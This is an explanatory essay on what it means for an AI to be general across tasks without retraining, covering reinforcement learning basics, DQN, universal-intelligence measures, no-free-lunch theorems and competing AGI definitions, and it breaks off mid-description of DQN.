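# Generality across tasks without retraining: a definition of general AI, and how far reinforcement learning has met it

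## What does it mean to call an AI general because it needs no rebuilding for each task?

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is the usual name for a machine that can do the wide range of intellectual tasks that people do. A narrow AI, by contrast, does only one job, such as translating text or playing chess. Researchers disagree about how to define AGI. Some compare the machine with human performance, while others ask whether it could replace human labour. By one long-standing definition, based on flexibility, an AI is general if the same system can handle many tasks without being rebuilt for each one.

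In the Strachey Lecture at Oxford on 24 February 2016, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future*, Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chief executive of the AI company DeepMind, said that DeepMind was building algorithms that learned from raw data rather than from rules written by programmers (Hassabis, 2016). The algorithms were also general, which he explained as the "same system or same set of algorithms" working "out of the box" across a wide range of environments and tasks. He said that people at DeepMind called this kind of AI "AGI".

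Hassabis's counter-example was Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Programmers had hand-written the rules it used to judge chess positions, and none of that work helped with any other game. Deep Blue could not even play noughts and crosses, he said, "without being totally reprogrammed from scratch". Kasparov could compete with the machine and also speak several languages, drive a car and tie his shoelaces. The match left Hassabis, then a student, more impressed by Kasparov's mind than by the computer.

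The contrast is persuasive, but it leaves a good deal open. A system and a set of algorithms are different things, so the "or" between them joins two different claims. Understanding the difference requires some knowledge of reinforcement learning, the method Hassabis put at the core of DeepMind's work.

### How reinforcement learning works

Reinforcement learning (RL) is training by trial and error. An agent, the program that makes the decisions, acts in an environment, such as a game, a simulator or the physical world. At each step the agent receives an observation, picks an action and gets a reward, a number that measures how well it is doing. Training makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. In the Atari game Breakout, for example, the player bounces a ball off a bat to knock bricks out of a wall. The observation is the picture on the screen, about 30,000 numbers per frame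 by Hassabis's count, the actions are the joystick moves, and the reward is the points scored. An environment together with a goal or reward makes a task.

The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. The value of a situation is the total reward that the agent can expect from there on if it keeps to its policy, and later rewards usually count for less than early ones. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length survey of the field, writes the total from time t onwards as

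G_t = r_t + γ·r_{t+1} + γ²·r_{t+2} + …

Here r is the reward at each step and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that is 15 steps away is worth 0.99¹⁵, or about 0.86. The same reward 17 steps away is worth about 0.84, so reaching it sooner is slightly better. The value of a situation is the average of G over everything that might happen next.

Noughts and crosses is simple enough to show how the learning proceeds. Suppose that the agent keeps a table with one entry for every position on the board, each entry an estimate of its chance of winning from there. Won positions have the entry 1, lost or drawn ones 0, and all the rest start at 0.5. The agent mostly makes the move that leads to the highest entry. Now and then it tries another, because otherwise it would never find out what the others are worth. After each of its ordinary moves it shifts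 the entry for the earlier position part of the way towards the entry for the later one:

V(earlier) ← V(earlier) + α·[V(later) − V(earlier)]

With α = 0.1, a position's estimate rises from 0.5 to 0.54 when the position leads to one estimated at 0.9. Over many games, these changes spread back from the final moves to the openings.

The number α, called the step size, is a hyperparameter, a setting that people choose before training begins. The discount factor is another. Training changes the entries in the table. Breakout has far too many possible screens for a table, so an agent that plays it uses a neural network, and training adjusts the numbers inside the network, called weights.

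The update rule is general in that it contains nothing specific to noughts and crosses. With a blank table for some other small game, the same rule would learn that game too. The finished table is not general, because it is useless for anything but noughts and crosses.

### Four senses, and ten games

"Without rebuilding" can mean at least four things, and they are easier to tell apart on a single example. Take ten video games, all with the same joystick and each with its own score. In Murphy's terms these call for multi-task learning, since the way the world behaves differs from game to game as well as the reward. (In multi-goal learning only the goal changes.)

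1. One algorithm, trained afresh on each task. The learning rule, the design of the network and the hyperparameters stay the same for all ten games. The weights do not. Training starts again for each game and ends with ten separate networks. The system fails if it cannot learn one of the games, or if the engineers have to alter the step size to get it through the seventh. That the network for one game cannot play the next is no failure at all in this sense.

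2. One network for many trained tasks. The engineers train a single set of weights on all ten games and then stop. After that, only what appears on the screen changes from game to game, along with whatever the network holds in short-term memory. The system fails if it plays eight games well and two badly, or if it plays all ten worse than ten specialists would because training on one game has spoiled another. An eleventh game falls outside the claim.

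3. One network that handles unseen tasks with fixed weights. The engineers train on seven of the games and hold three back. Then they freeze the weights and let the network play the three. It fails if it scores no better than an untrained network, or if it succeeds only after further training.

4. One system that keeps learning. The ten games arrive one after another and training never officially ends. The weights go on changing. What stays fixed is the learning procedure, and the system carries forward whatever it has learned, because nobody resets it or swaps in a fresh copy. It fails if learning the tenth game has wiped out the first, which researchers call catastrophic interference. It also fails if nine games' worth of experience has been no help with the tenth, or if the engineers have to restart it.

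A system tested on games held back from training, as in the third sense, can succeed in two ways. In zero-shot generalisation, it plays well at the first attempt, without practice. In in-context adaptation, it may start badly but improves over one or more attempts, because the network remembers what has happened so far, though its weights do not change. A test that allows only one attempt will miss in-context adaptation.

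How much the held-back games differ from the training games also matters. Murphy describes video games that generate a new random level each time the agent starts, giving it a stream of related tasks. Handling a new level of a familiar game is much easier than handling a new game, but people call both "unseen".

On the standard view of RL, the agent's job is to find a good policy efficiently, and it may stop once it has one. Abel and Precup (2023), in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, formally define a continual learner as an agent that can be understood as searching indefinitely. A problem is continual if all the best agents for it are continual learners. In noughts and crosses, the table settles and learning ends if the step size α shrinks to zero, but if α stays above zero, the table can follow an opponent who slowly changes their play. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour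 of continual learning for deployed systems, gives a related example in which the agent learns its own step size, which never converges to zero, and the agent never settles on one set of weights. Whether a problem counts as continual therefore depends partly on the policies the learner can choose from and the rule by which it learns.

The four senses do not quite form a scale on which each includes the one before. A network with frozen weights could play three unfamiliar games very well, yet retain nothing of them once its memory is cleared. A system that never stops learning could play every new game very badly at first and still master a hundred of them over the years. It is not obvious which of the two better deserves the word "general", and the phrase "without rebuilding" does not settle the question.

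### What the Atari agent achieved

The lecture's main example was DQN (deep Q-network), an agent that learned to play dozens of Atari games from the screen pixels and the score. Hassabis called it a general AI within the constraints of Atari games. He said that "a single system has to play all the different games without any changes", specifying that the hyperparameters and other settings stayed the same. A year earlier, in *From Pixels to Actions*, Kumaran and Hassabis (2015) had used "out of the box" in the same sense, to describe an agent with the same network architecture and tuning parameters in every game.

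Neither list includes the weights, because DeepMind trained a separate network for each game. In videos that Hassabis showed, the untrained agent immediately lost its three lives at Space Invaders, and it needed about a day of play to become better than any human. At Breakout, the agent still missed the ball most of the time after 100 games. After 300 it was about as good as a person, and after another 200 it had learned to dig a tunnel at the side and send the ball round behind the wall.

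So DQN was general only in the first sense, that one algorithm could be trained afresh on each task. This was still an advance on Deep Blue. To move Deep Blue to another game, programmers would have had to work out how to play it well and write that down, whereas DeepMind could move DQN by training it again, which took a day or two of computer time. But a network trained on Breakout had learned nothing about driving, and there is no reason to think it could have played Enduro, a racing game, with any skill.

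DQN compares less favorably with Kasparov than it appeared to in the lecture. Kasparov plays chess and drives with the same brain, and he did not lose his skill at chess when he learned to drive. Hassabis admired this ability of one system to keep learning, which the Atari experiments did not test.

Even "the same algorithm" is an imprecise standard. DeepMind supplied the list of available actions and the score for each game, so a person still had to specify the task. When Hassabis moved on to a racing simulator and 3D mazes, he described the agent as effectively the same system "with a few tweaks", but he did not say how much change would count as a rebuild.

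AlphaGo, the Go program that took up much of the lecture, raises the same difficulty. Hassabis contrasted it with Deep Blue and stressed that it combined general-purpose methods (deep learning, reinforcement learning and tree search). But it was trained only on Go, first on 100,000 games by strong amateurs and then on millions of games against itself. The panel for Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) discussed AlphaGo in its 2021 report. In the chapter *What are the prospects for more general artificial intelligence?*, the panel granted that the methodology was general and added, "but the Go player was not". It classed AlphaGo as narrow AI. Both descriptions are right, because the panel was judging the trained program and Hassabis was judging the method.

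### Which changes count as retraining

Murphy's account of an agent gives a workable line between learning and remembering. Two things inside the agent change as it goes along. One is its internal state z, which the agent revises at every step from its last action a and the new observation o:

z_{t+1} = SU(z_t, a_t, o_{t+1})

(SU stands for "state update".) The other is the set of policy parameters θ, which in a neural network are the weights. A separate learning algorithm 𝒜 changes these, possibly on a slower time scale:

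θ_t = 𝒜(θ_{t−1}, a_t, z_t, r_t)

A system adapts through memory when z changes, and it is being trained when θ changes. Training it for a new task is retraining, whether θ starts from random numbers or from an earlier network.

By this definition, fine-tuning counts as retraining, because engineers train an existing network a little further on data from the new task. So does test-time training, in which the system updates its own weights on the test task while solving it. Reprogramming, by contrast, means that people rewrite the code. For an agent built on a language model, it makes sense to count changes to the harness as reprogramming too. The harness is the software around the model that gives it observations, memory and tools. If an engineer writes a new harness for each game, the engineer has adapted the agent to that game, even if the model's weights never change.

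| Change made for a new task | One algorithm, trained afresh | One network, trained tasks | One network, unseen tasks | One system that keeps learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reprogramming | No | No | No | No |
| Retraining from scratch | Yes | No | No | No |
| Fine-tuning | Yes, if the recipe is the same each time | No | No | Only as part of the system's own learning |
| Test-time training | Yes | No | No | Yes, if the system keeps the result |
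| Adaptation through memory | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The column for a system that keeps learning allows weights to change but rules out retraining from scratch, a distinction that needs some defence. *Position* compares two ways of updating a deployed agent. In the first, a company deploys an agent with a fixed policy, and its performance declines as the world changes. When performance falls below a level that human experts have set as acceptable, the company retrains the agent and the decline begins again, producing a sawtooth pattern. In the second, the agent decides for itself when and how to update, with no human intervention. Weights change in both cases, but *Position* describes periodic retraining as treating deployment as a series of separate problems, each of which ends, whereas the continual learner never stops searching.

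There are two objections to retraining a system for a new task. The first is that its weights had to change, which means that what it already knew was not enough. The second is that somebody had to step in. Test-time training changes the weights without anyone stepping in, so only the first objection applies to it. Only the second applies to a hand-written harness, because a person has to write it but the weights stay the same.

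The distinction between memory and weights is also less sharp than the two equations suggest. Murphy notes that, in the simplest case, the internal state can be a record of everything the agent has observed and done, although such a record takes a lot of time and space to work with. An agent with a long enough record, and a network good at using it, might learn a new game about as thoroughly as it would through training. The main difference between this agent and a system that keeps learning would then be whether the record is kept for the next game.

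### How the common wording slides

Most descriptions of general AI do not keep these senses apart, often because of a few imprecise words. The Stanford panel saw progress on three abilities: learning without labels or outside prompting, a single system learning continually across many domains "without requiring extensive retraining for each", and carrying knowledge from one task to new situations "with little or no additional training". "Extensive" allows a moderate amount of retraining. "Little or no" covers both a network with frozen weights and one that engineers have fine-tuned, which the table above separates.

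The same chapter reports that transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, could reach state-of-the-art results on difficult tasks "either immediately" or after some fine-tuning. Counting both was reasonable in the panel's survey of progress, but success after fine-tuning shows only that a network's existing weights were a good starting point, not that they could already do the task. If engineers fine-tune a fresh copy for every task, they end up with a collection of specialists, much as DeepMind did with Atari.

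More recent reference works have the same problem. IEEE's *Artificial general intelligence*, an entry in the engineering society's online technology guide, describes generality as the capacity to acquire new skills efficiently, to reason about unfamiliar situations and to carry knowledge between settings "without task-specific retraining". Acquiring a skill efficiently normally involves some training, so the definition requires a system both to learn quickly and to need no training. One system might do both, but we would learn little about one ability from a test of the other. IEEE also reports a recurring argument that current systems owe their breadth to enormous training corpora. With a corpus that large, it is hard to establish that a task is new to the system, and therefore hard to test how it reasons about unfamiliar situations.

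Another common definition requires an AGI to solve novel problems without task-specific *reprogramming*. This differs from requiring no retraining, though many readers will take the two to mean the same thing. DQN learned Atari games without being reprogrammed for each one, but it had to be retrained every time.

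## How can generality across tasks be defined precisely enough to measure?

The phrase "without rebuilding" describes a kind of system but gives no way to rank two of them. Measuring generality requires deciding which tasks count, how much weight each one gets, and whether it matters how a system acquired its skill. One network may need years of practice to master ten games and another an afternoon, but a list of final scores would not show the difference. The leading definitions differ widely on these choices.

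### A sum over every environment

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, made the broadest choice of tasks, which was everything a computer could simulate. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, and Marcus Hutter began with an informal definition distilled from about 70 that psychologists and AI researchers had offered. Intelligence, on this view, is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They turned it into a formula:

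Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, including its rewards. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, which is at most 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. K is low for a string of a trillion zeros, which a short program can print in a loop, and very high for a string of a trillion random digits. The sum runs over all computable environments, and each extra bit of program length halves an environment's weight.

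Some such weighting is unavoidable, because equal positive weights on infinitely many environments would add up to infinity. Legg and Hutter gave more weight to simpler environments because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence. Intelligence tests rely on the same principle. When asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8, people answer 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the first four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth.

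Deep Blue scores badly on this measure. Its expected reward at chess is very high, but the measure gives chess little weight because chess is complex, and Deep Blue gets almost no reward in other environments. Legg and Hutter compared it with a crude learner that keeps a table of its observations, actions and the rewards that followed. The crude learner plays terrible chess, but its total is higher because it can exploit simple patterns in many environments.

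In a toy example with three environments, a specialist gets full reward in environment A and none in the other two, while a generalist gets 0.6 in all three.

| Environment | K | Weight, 2^(−K) | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.6 |
| B | 3 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.6 |
| C | 5 | 0.03125 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Weighted total | | | 0.25 | 0.244 |

The specialist wins narrowly because A carries more weight than B and C together. If A instead has a K of 3 and B a K of 2, the specialist's total falls to 0.125 while the generalist's stays at 0.244. The ranking reverses even though neither agent has changed.

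### The choice of reference machine

That swap can happen because the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Legg and Hutter measured K on a reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) gives the example of a machine resembling Lisp, a programming language built around lists. Environments that a list can describe compactly have short programs on such a machine, so they count for more. A machine resembling Prolog, which works with logical rules, would give more weight to environments with a logical structure.

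A theorem limits how much the choice of reference machine can change K. Any reference machine can imitate any other by first running a translation program, so changing machines can lengthen K by at most the length of that program, whatever the environment. Because K is in the exponent of an environment's weight, even a fixed number of bits that would be negligible for many purposes can matter here. A translation program of 20 bits, which is very short, allows the weight of one environment to change by a factor of about a million.

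*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that for any policy a computer can carry out, even doing nothing, some choice of reference machine brings the policy's score as close to the maximum as one likes. The construction uses an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows the policy, but pays zero reward forever after the first departure from it. The reference machine is chosen so that this environment has a very short program and therefore outweighs all the others combined. Any agent that departs from the policy then loses nearly all the reward it could have earned.

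The same trick can instead lower the score of AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, which gets the highest possible score on its own reference machine. If the most heavily weighted environment penalizes whatever action AIXI takes first and rewards every other action, AIXI scores close to zero. Leike and Hutter concluded that the measure is entirely subjective, a conclusion that carries some weight because Hutter was one of the two people who proposed the measure.

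Defenders can reply that nobody would choose such a machine, and Leike and Hutter called the machines in their own proofs unnatural. But "natural" is hard to define. An earlier attempt to identify the simplest machines by how easily they imitate one another failed because the calculation has no stable solution. Requiring a short translator to and from some standard machine leaves open which machine should be the standard.

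Legg and Hutter had seen the problem in 2007. They expected that switching between simple reference machines would make little difference to highly intelligent agents, which do well almost anywhere. Legg and Veness then tried a practical version of the measure. Their reference machine ran a programming language with eight symbols, plus an instruction they added for producing random symbols. They generated programs at random, treated each as an environment, and averaged the rewards each learning agent collected. For most agents, they drew 10,000 programs per test.

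With 100,000 steps of interaction per environment, the agents ranked in the order Legg and Veness had expected. An agent acting at random scored zero. One that ignored its observations and mostly repeated whichever action had brought the most reward did a little better, several standard RL algorithms did better still, and a computable approximation of AIXI scored highest. The results were much the same when Legg and Veness changed the number of symbols on the machine's tape or the order in which it delivered observation and reward.

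This is encouraging but limited. Legg and Veness changed details of one language but never replaced it, and they acknowledged that this amounted to a single data point. The agents could also be roughly ranked, with each plausibly better than the last at nearly everything. The choice of machine matters most when two agents are good at different things, as in the toy example, and the experiment included no such pair.

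Another objection, which applies on any reference machine, is that the sum includes every computable task but mostly measures performance on simple ones. Almost all environments have a K above 100, as *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) notes, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on those at or below 100. An environment with a K of 100 has a weight of about 8 × 10⁻³¹. Whether this is a fault depends on how far one accepts Occam's razor, which *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects as a basis for the definition.

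### No free lunch

Weighting all tasks equally would make the measure useless, even when the number of tasks is finite. This follows from the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready developed in the 1990s. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) summarizes them as showing that all learning algorithms perform equally under a uniform distribution over problems.

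Suppose, for example, that four objects are each secretly labelled 0 or 1, and a learner sees three of the labels and has to guess the fourth. The 16 possible labellings form eight pairs that agree on the first three labels and differ on the last. Whatever the learner guesses after seeing 1, 1, 1, it is right for one labelling in that pair and wrong for the other, and the same is true of the other seven pairs. A learner that continues the pattern is therefore right in 8 of the 16 cases, and so is a learner that always guesses the opposite.

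Wolpert illustrates this with two scientists who have the same set of favourite algorithms. Both test the algorithms on data held back from training, but one picks the best performer and the other picks the worst. Averaged over all possible problems, the two choices do equally well on new data.

The theorem rules out a learner that is best over all possible tasks when every task counts the same, so a claim to generality has to restrict or weight the tasks. A learner could still be better than its rivals on all the tasks anyone will ever meet. Igel and Toussaint show in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that, for a finite set of problems, all algorithms tie if and only if the problems are equally likely and the set is closed under permutation, meaning that it contains every scrambled version of each problem. If such a set included a map of a smooth hill, it would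 also have to include every map made by cutting up that one and shuffling the pieces. The problems that people care about are unlikely to form such a set, because most shuffled maps are noise.

*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) presents evidence that real problems are special in a way that one learner can exploit. Almost all datasets drawn from a uniform distribution are incompressible, and no model can learn anything from them, but real datasets compress well. The researchers rearranged tables of data, on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements, into images and trained neural networks designed for pictures on them. The tables had no spatial structure, yet the networks learned to predict the labels, with accuracy that the researchers could partly guarantee in advance. They also found that GPT-3, an early large language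 model, assigned higher probability to number sequences that came from short formulas. Even an untrained network of the same design did so too.

This work concerns prediction from fixed datasets rather than agents that act, so it bears only indirectly on RL. Wolpert warns that showing the real world to be non-uniform does not by itself justify any particular algorithm, because the algorithm has to fit the particular way in which the world is non-uniform. This work does identify such a fit, which Wolpert says is often missing, because the data and the networks share a preference for simplicity.

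Legg and Hutter replied to the no-free-lunch objection by pointing out that their weights are not uniform, so the theorem does not apply. That is correct, but their reply then depends entirely on the weights, which depend on the reference machine. Legg and Veness suggested that this could be solved in principle by building a more complex reference machine that resembles the real world, so that a task's weight reflects how often an agent would meet it. No one has built such a machine. In practice, people who measure generality use a chosen list of tasks in place of the weights.

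### Efficiency at acquiring skill

Engineers can prepare for a list of tasks, a weakness that a sum over all environments largely avoids. With enough data and computing time, they can train a system on each listed task, or on very similar ones, and it will look general. To address this problem, *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking into account its priors, its experience and the difficulty of generalising.

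Priors are whatever the system has before it starts learning, such as rules its programmers wrote. Experience is the practice or data it then receives. Generalisation difficulty is roughly how far the tasks it must perform depart from what its priors and experience prepared it for. Skill is only the output of the learning process. If two systems start with similar knowledge and reach the same skill at the same tasks, the one that needed less experience is more intelligent.

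In the ten-game example, suppose one team trains a network for the equivalent of a century on each game, while another team's network reaches the same scores after a day on each. Despite the tie, the second network is far more intelligent on Chollet's definition, because it needed much less experience to acquire the same skill. If the first team adds another ten games, with another century of practice on each, its network becomes broader but no more intelligent. Chollet argues that unlimited priors or unlimited experience can produce high skill at any number of tasks with little or no power to generalise. The extra breadth reflects the engineers' effort and does not extend beyond the training data.

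Legg and Hutter deliberately took the opposite position. One objection to their definition was that an enormous look-up table of prepared answers could score well without any intelligence. They replied that they did not care how an agent achieved its results. Leike and Hutter later proved that such a table can come arbitrarily close to AIXI's score by storing the actions AIXI would take over a large enough number of initial steps. The table would be impossibly large, but it would be among the most intelligent agents possible by Legg and Hutter's formula, whereas it would have close to no intelligence by Chollet's definition because its priors contain every answer.

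Efficiency is harder to measure than performance. The Atari agent's frames of play can at least be counted, but the size of a language model's training corpus again makes it hard to tell how much relevant experience the model has had. Chollet responded by devising tasks on which prior study should help little. His ARC-AGI tests use abstract puzzles that are easy for ordinary people and hard to solve by memorising. A later version, ARC-AGI-3, replaces the puzzles with small games that come without instructions.

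*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that tying the definition so closely to a specific class of puzzle risks measuring aptitude for those puzzles instead of general intelligence. This objection is stronger against the benchmark than against the definition, which could in principle cover any set of tasks. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is one sign of intelligence but questions whether it covers everything people mean by the word. This doubt is about the definition itself, but it matters little for measuring generality, since a system can be good at learning new tasks whether or not intelligence involves more than that.

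Chollet also gave up on measuring intelligence over all possible tasks. He argued that every measure has a scope, and that the sensible scope for general AI is the range of tasks humans can do, with AI systems compared against people who start with similar knowledge.

### Comparing machines with people

In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind also used human performance as the standard, but they measured skill instead of the speed of acquiring it. Their framework has two axes, performance and generality. As *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes them, performance is the depth of a system's capabilities compared with people at a given task, and generality is "the range of tasks for which an AI system reaches a target performance threshold".

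Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, rank general systems by how well they perform on most tasks compared with skilled adults. A "Competent" system performs at the 50th percentile or better, an "Expert" system at the 90th, and a "Virtuoso" system at the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. General systems had reached the level below these, "Emerging", by about 2024. AlphaGo counts as Virtuoso, but only as a narrow system.

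Suppose that a system plays four of the ten games better than 95 per cent of skilled players and the other six better than 60 per cent. Under this scheme, it is Competent as a generalist (if ten games were a wide enough range to count), because it passes the 50th percentile on all ten. It is not Expert, because it passes the 90th percentile on only four. The axes have to be separate because making AlphaGo even better at Go would not make it any more general.

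The generality axis is much coarser than the performance axis, since it classes systems only as narrow or general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected to this two-way split and proposed five levels of generality, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such criteria. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) adapts the framework by adding a middle category, "broad", for systems that handle diverse tasks in several domains. The addition is reasonable, but the framework still lacks a fixed set of tasks, which is a bigger gap. Google DeepMind's own follow-up, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), acknowledges that existing tests do not cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people. It proposes a taxonomy of cognitive abilities as a basis for better tests.

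*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. To make this measurable, the paper uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists derived from decades of test results. It divides cognition into ten areas and tests each for a maximum of 10 points, so a total score of 100 per cent means AGI.

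| Area (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory: storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory: retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Both models are now old, so their total scores don't show how the systems of late 2026 would perform. Their scores on individual abilities are still informative. The mathematics score rose from 4 to the maximum between the two models, while the score for storing new long-term memories stayed at zero.

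Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to weighting the ten areas equally. A system that scores 90 per cent for speed and zero for storing memories gets 9 points towards AGI from those two areas, but Reynolds doubts that a system unable to retain new information between sessions is generally intelligent. Such a system could still score 90 per cent overall. If Hendrycks and colleagues had multiplied the ten scores instead of adding them, GPT-5 would have scored zero.

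Equal weights are less of a problem when people take the test. As Legg and Hutter note, standard human intelligence tests all measure approximately the same thing, because someone who does well on one usually does well on the others, so changing the weights would change the ranking of people only slightly. GPT-5's scores, however, range from 0 to 10, so its total depends heavily on the weights, much as the specialist's total did in the toy example. A theory of how abilities correlate in people may not apply well to machines. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that the AI debate over general intelligence has made little reference to research on human intelligence tests, although psychology defines the term.

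### Does "general" name anything?

Chollet, Morris and Hendrycks all use people as the standard of generality. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who led AI research at Meta for years, thinks this is a mistake. In a Paris talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he said AGI was a misnomer because human intelligence is "actually quite specialized". On a podcast, he called the concept of general intelligence "complete BS". The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reported that Hassabis publicly replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect".

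*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, a 2026 position paper by Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and a fourth author, argues that evolution fitted people for the skills they needed to survive, and that we overlook the skills we lack because we cannot perceive our own blind spots. Walking feels easier to us than chess, but engineers find it harder to reproduce. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player in history, but ordinary computer programs beat him comfortably, so the paper considers him good only in comparison with other humans, who are bad at chess. People also cannot navigate by echo, as bats can.

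Hassabis replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and Elon Musk endorsed the reply. A universal intelligence would perform well in every computable environment, while a general one only needs to be capable of learning anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Hassabis holds that the human brain can do this, much as a Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer, can run any program. On this account, Carlsen's losses to computers are irrelevant, and what matters is that a brain which evolved without chess could learn the game at all.

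Goldfeder and colleagues respond that people are neither universal nor general in this sense. They consider it far from obvious that brains resemble Turing machines, even under ideal conditions. Even if brains do, real people have limited time, memory and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

LeCun and Hassabis disagree less about the facts than their tone suggests. Legg and Hutter had already remarked that much of the human brain is specialised for processing the senses, and wondered whether people would score much higher on their measure than some learning algorithms. Chollet called human intelligence general only in a limited sense. Everyone in the dispute accepts that people can learn an unusual variety of things but cannot do everything. LeCun compares human abilities with all possible tasks, of which they cover almost none, while Hassabis compares them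 with the abilities of other known systems, next to which they look very broad.

Each side also has a weak argument. Hassabis appeals to unlimited time and memory, but with those a cheap laptop could also run any learning program. His claim becomes interesting only when those resources are limited, and then it resembles Chollet's question about how efficiently a system learns. Goldfeder and colleagues use the no-free-lunch theorem to argue that true generality is infeasible, and they reject Legg and Hutter's definition because no agent with finite resources could do well in all computable environments. But that definition places every agent on a scale and doesn't require any agent to reach the top. Unlike the theorem, it also gives some environments more weight than others.

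Their better argument is about resources. If a system divides a fixed amount of energy among more and more tasks, each task gets less, and a specialist in one task will outperform it. This holds if what the system learns for one task is useless for the others. If tasks share structure, as Goldblum and colleagues found for real datasets, what it learns for one task can help with another, and the generalist may lose little or even gain. Whether it loses or gains has to be tested, and the result may differ from one set of tasks to the next.

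Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI with superhuman adaptable intelligence, which can learn to exceed people at anything important that people do and can also fill in skills that people lack. They would measure it by how quickly it adapts to new tasks. This avoids an ever-growing list of abilities that a system must already have, but "important" is no easier to define than "general". Somebody still has to choose the tasks used to measure adaptation speed, and that choice will favour some systems over others.

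Despite their quarrel over the word, LeCun and Hassabis both argued at Davos in January 2026, in separate remarks, that large language models were not a path to human-level intelligence, and Hassabis called then-current systems "nowhere near" AGI (Fortune, 2026).

### Which sense each definition captures

Goldfeder and colleagues sort definitions of AGI partly by whether the system must be able to do tasks out of the box or must be able to learn them. This distinction also helps match the definitions to the four senses of "without rebuilding".

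| Definition | Closest sense | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | One algorithm, trained afresh on each task | Whether learning happens in the weights or in memory |
| Chollet | One network that handles unseen tasks, though its weights may change | How many tasks the system has already mastered |
| Morris and colleagues | One network for many trained tasks | How the system acquired its skills |
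| Hendrycks and colleagues | One network for many trained tasks | Most of what continual learning involves |
| Goldfeder and colleagues | One algorithm, trained afresh, or one system that keeps learning | Whether one system must do everything |

In Legg and Hutter's formula, the agent enters every environment with an empty history, and anything it learns there counts as part of its behaviour. This description fits both a learning algorithm that starts from blank weights each time and a frozen network that adapts through memory, so the formula cannot distinguish the first sense of generality from the third. Because nothing carries over from one environment to the next, the formula tests the fourth sense only where a single environment contains a series of tasks.

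Chollet's definition comes closest to the third sense because it rewards coping with what a system was not prepared for, but it does not require fixed weights. A network that needed a few minutes of fine-tuning on a new game could score higher than a frozen one that needed hours of play to adapt through memory. An algorithm trained afresh on each task would also get some credit if it learned quickly.

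The two human yardsticks mainly test the second sense. Morris and colleagues give more weight to what a system can do than to the process behind it, so a system trained on every task could pass. Their description of a general system includes learning new skills, which partly covers the third and fourth senses, but only as one kind of task among many. In the scheme of Hendrycks and colleagues, on-the-spot reasoning is closest to the third sense and storing long-term memories is closest to the fourth, and each counts for a tenth of the total score.

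Superhuman adaptable intelligence allows a separate specialist for every task, if the same method can produce each one quickly. That is close to what Hassabis called general in 2016. By 2024, he was describing AGI as a system able to do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do" (quoted by Goldfeder and colleagues). DQN was a step towards generality in the 2016 sense, but the 2024 description requires one system that has all the skills at once.

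## How far can one learning algorithm go when it is trained afresh on each task?

To test generality in the 2016 sense, researchers need only a varied set of tasks and an algorithm that nobody adjusts between tasks. Atari games became the usual set. Researchers have since gradually reduced how much people have to write or tune by hand, and much of that work started from DQN.

### How DQN learns

*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) introduced DQN and tested it on seven Atari games. The program turns each frame grey, shrinks it and crops it to 84 by 84 pixels. It then stacks the last four frames, because a single frame of Breakout does not show which way the ball is moving. The stack goes into a convolutional neural network, which detects the same small visual patterns wherever they appear in an image. The network outputs one number for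 each action the game allows (between 4 and 18, depending on the game).

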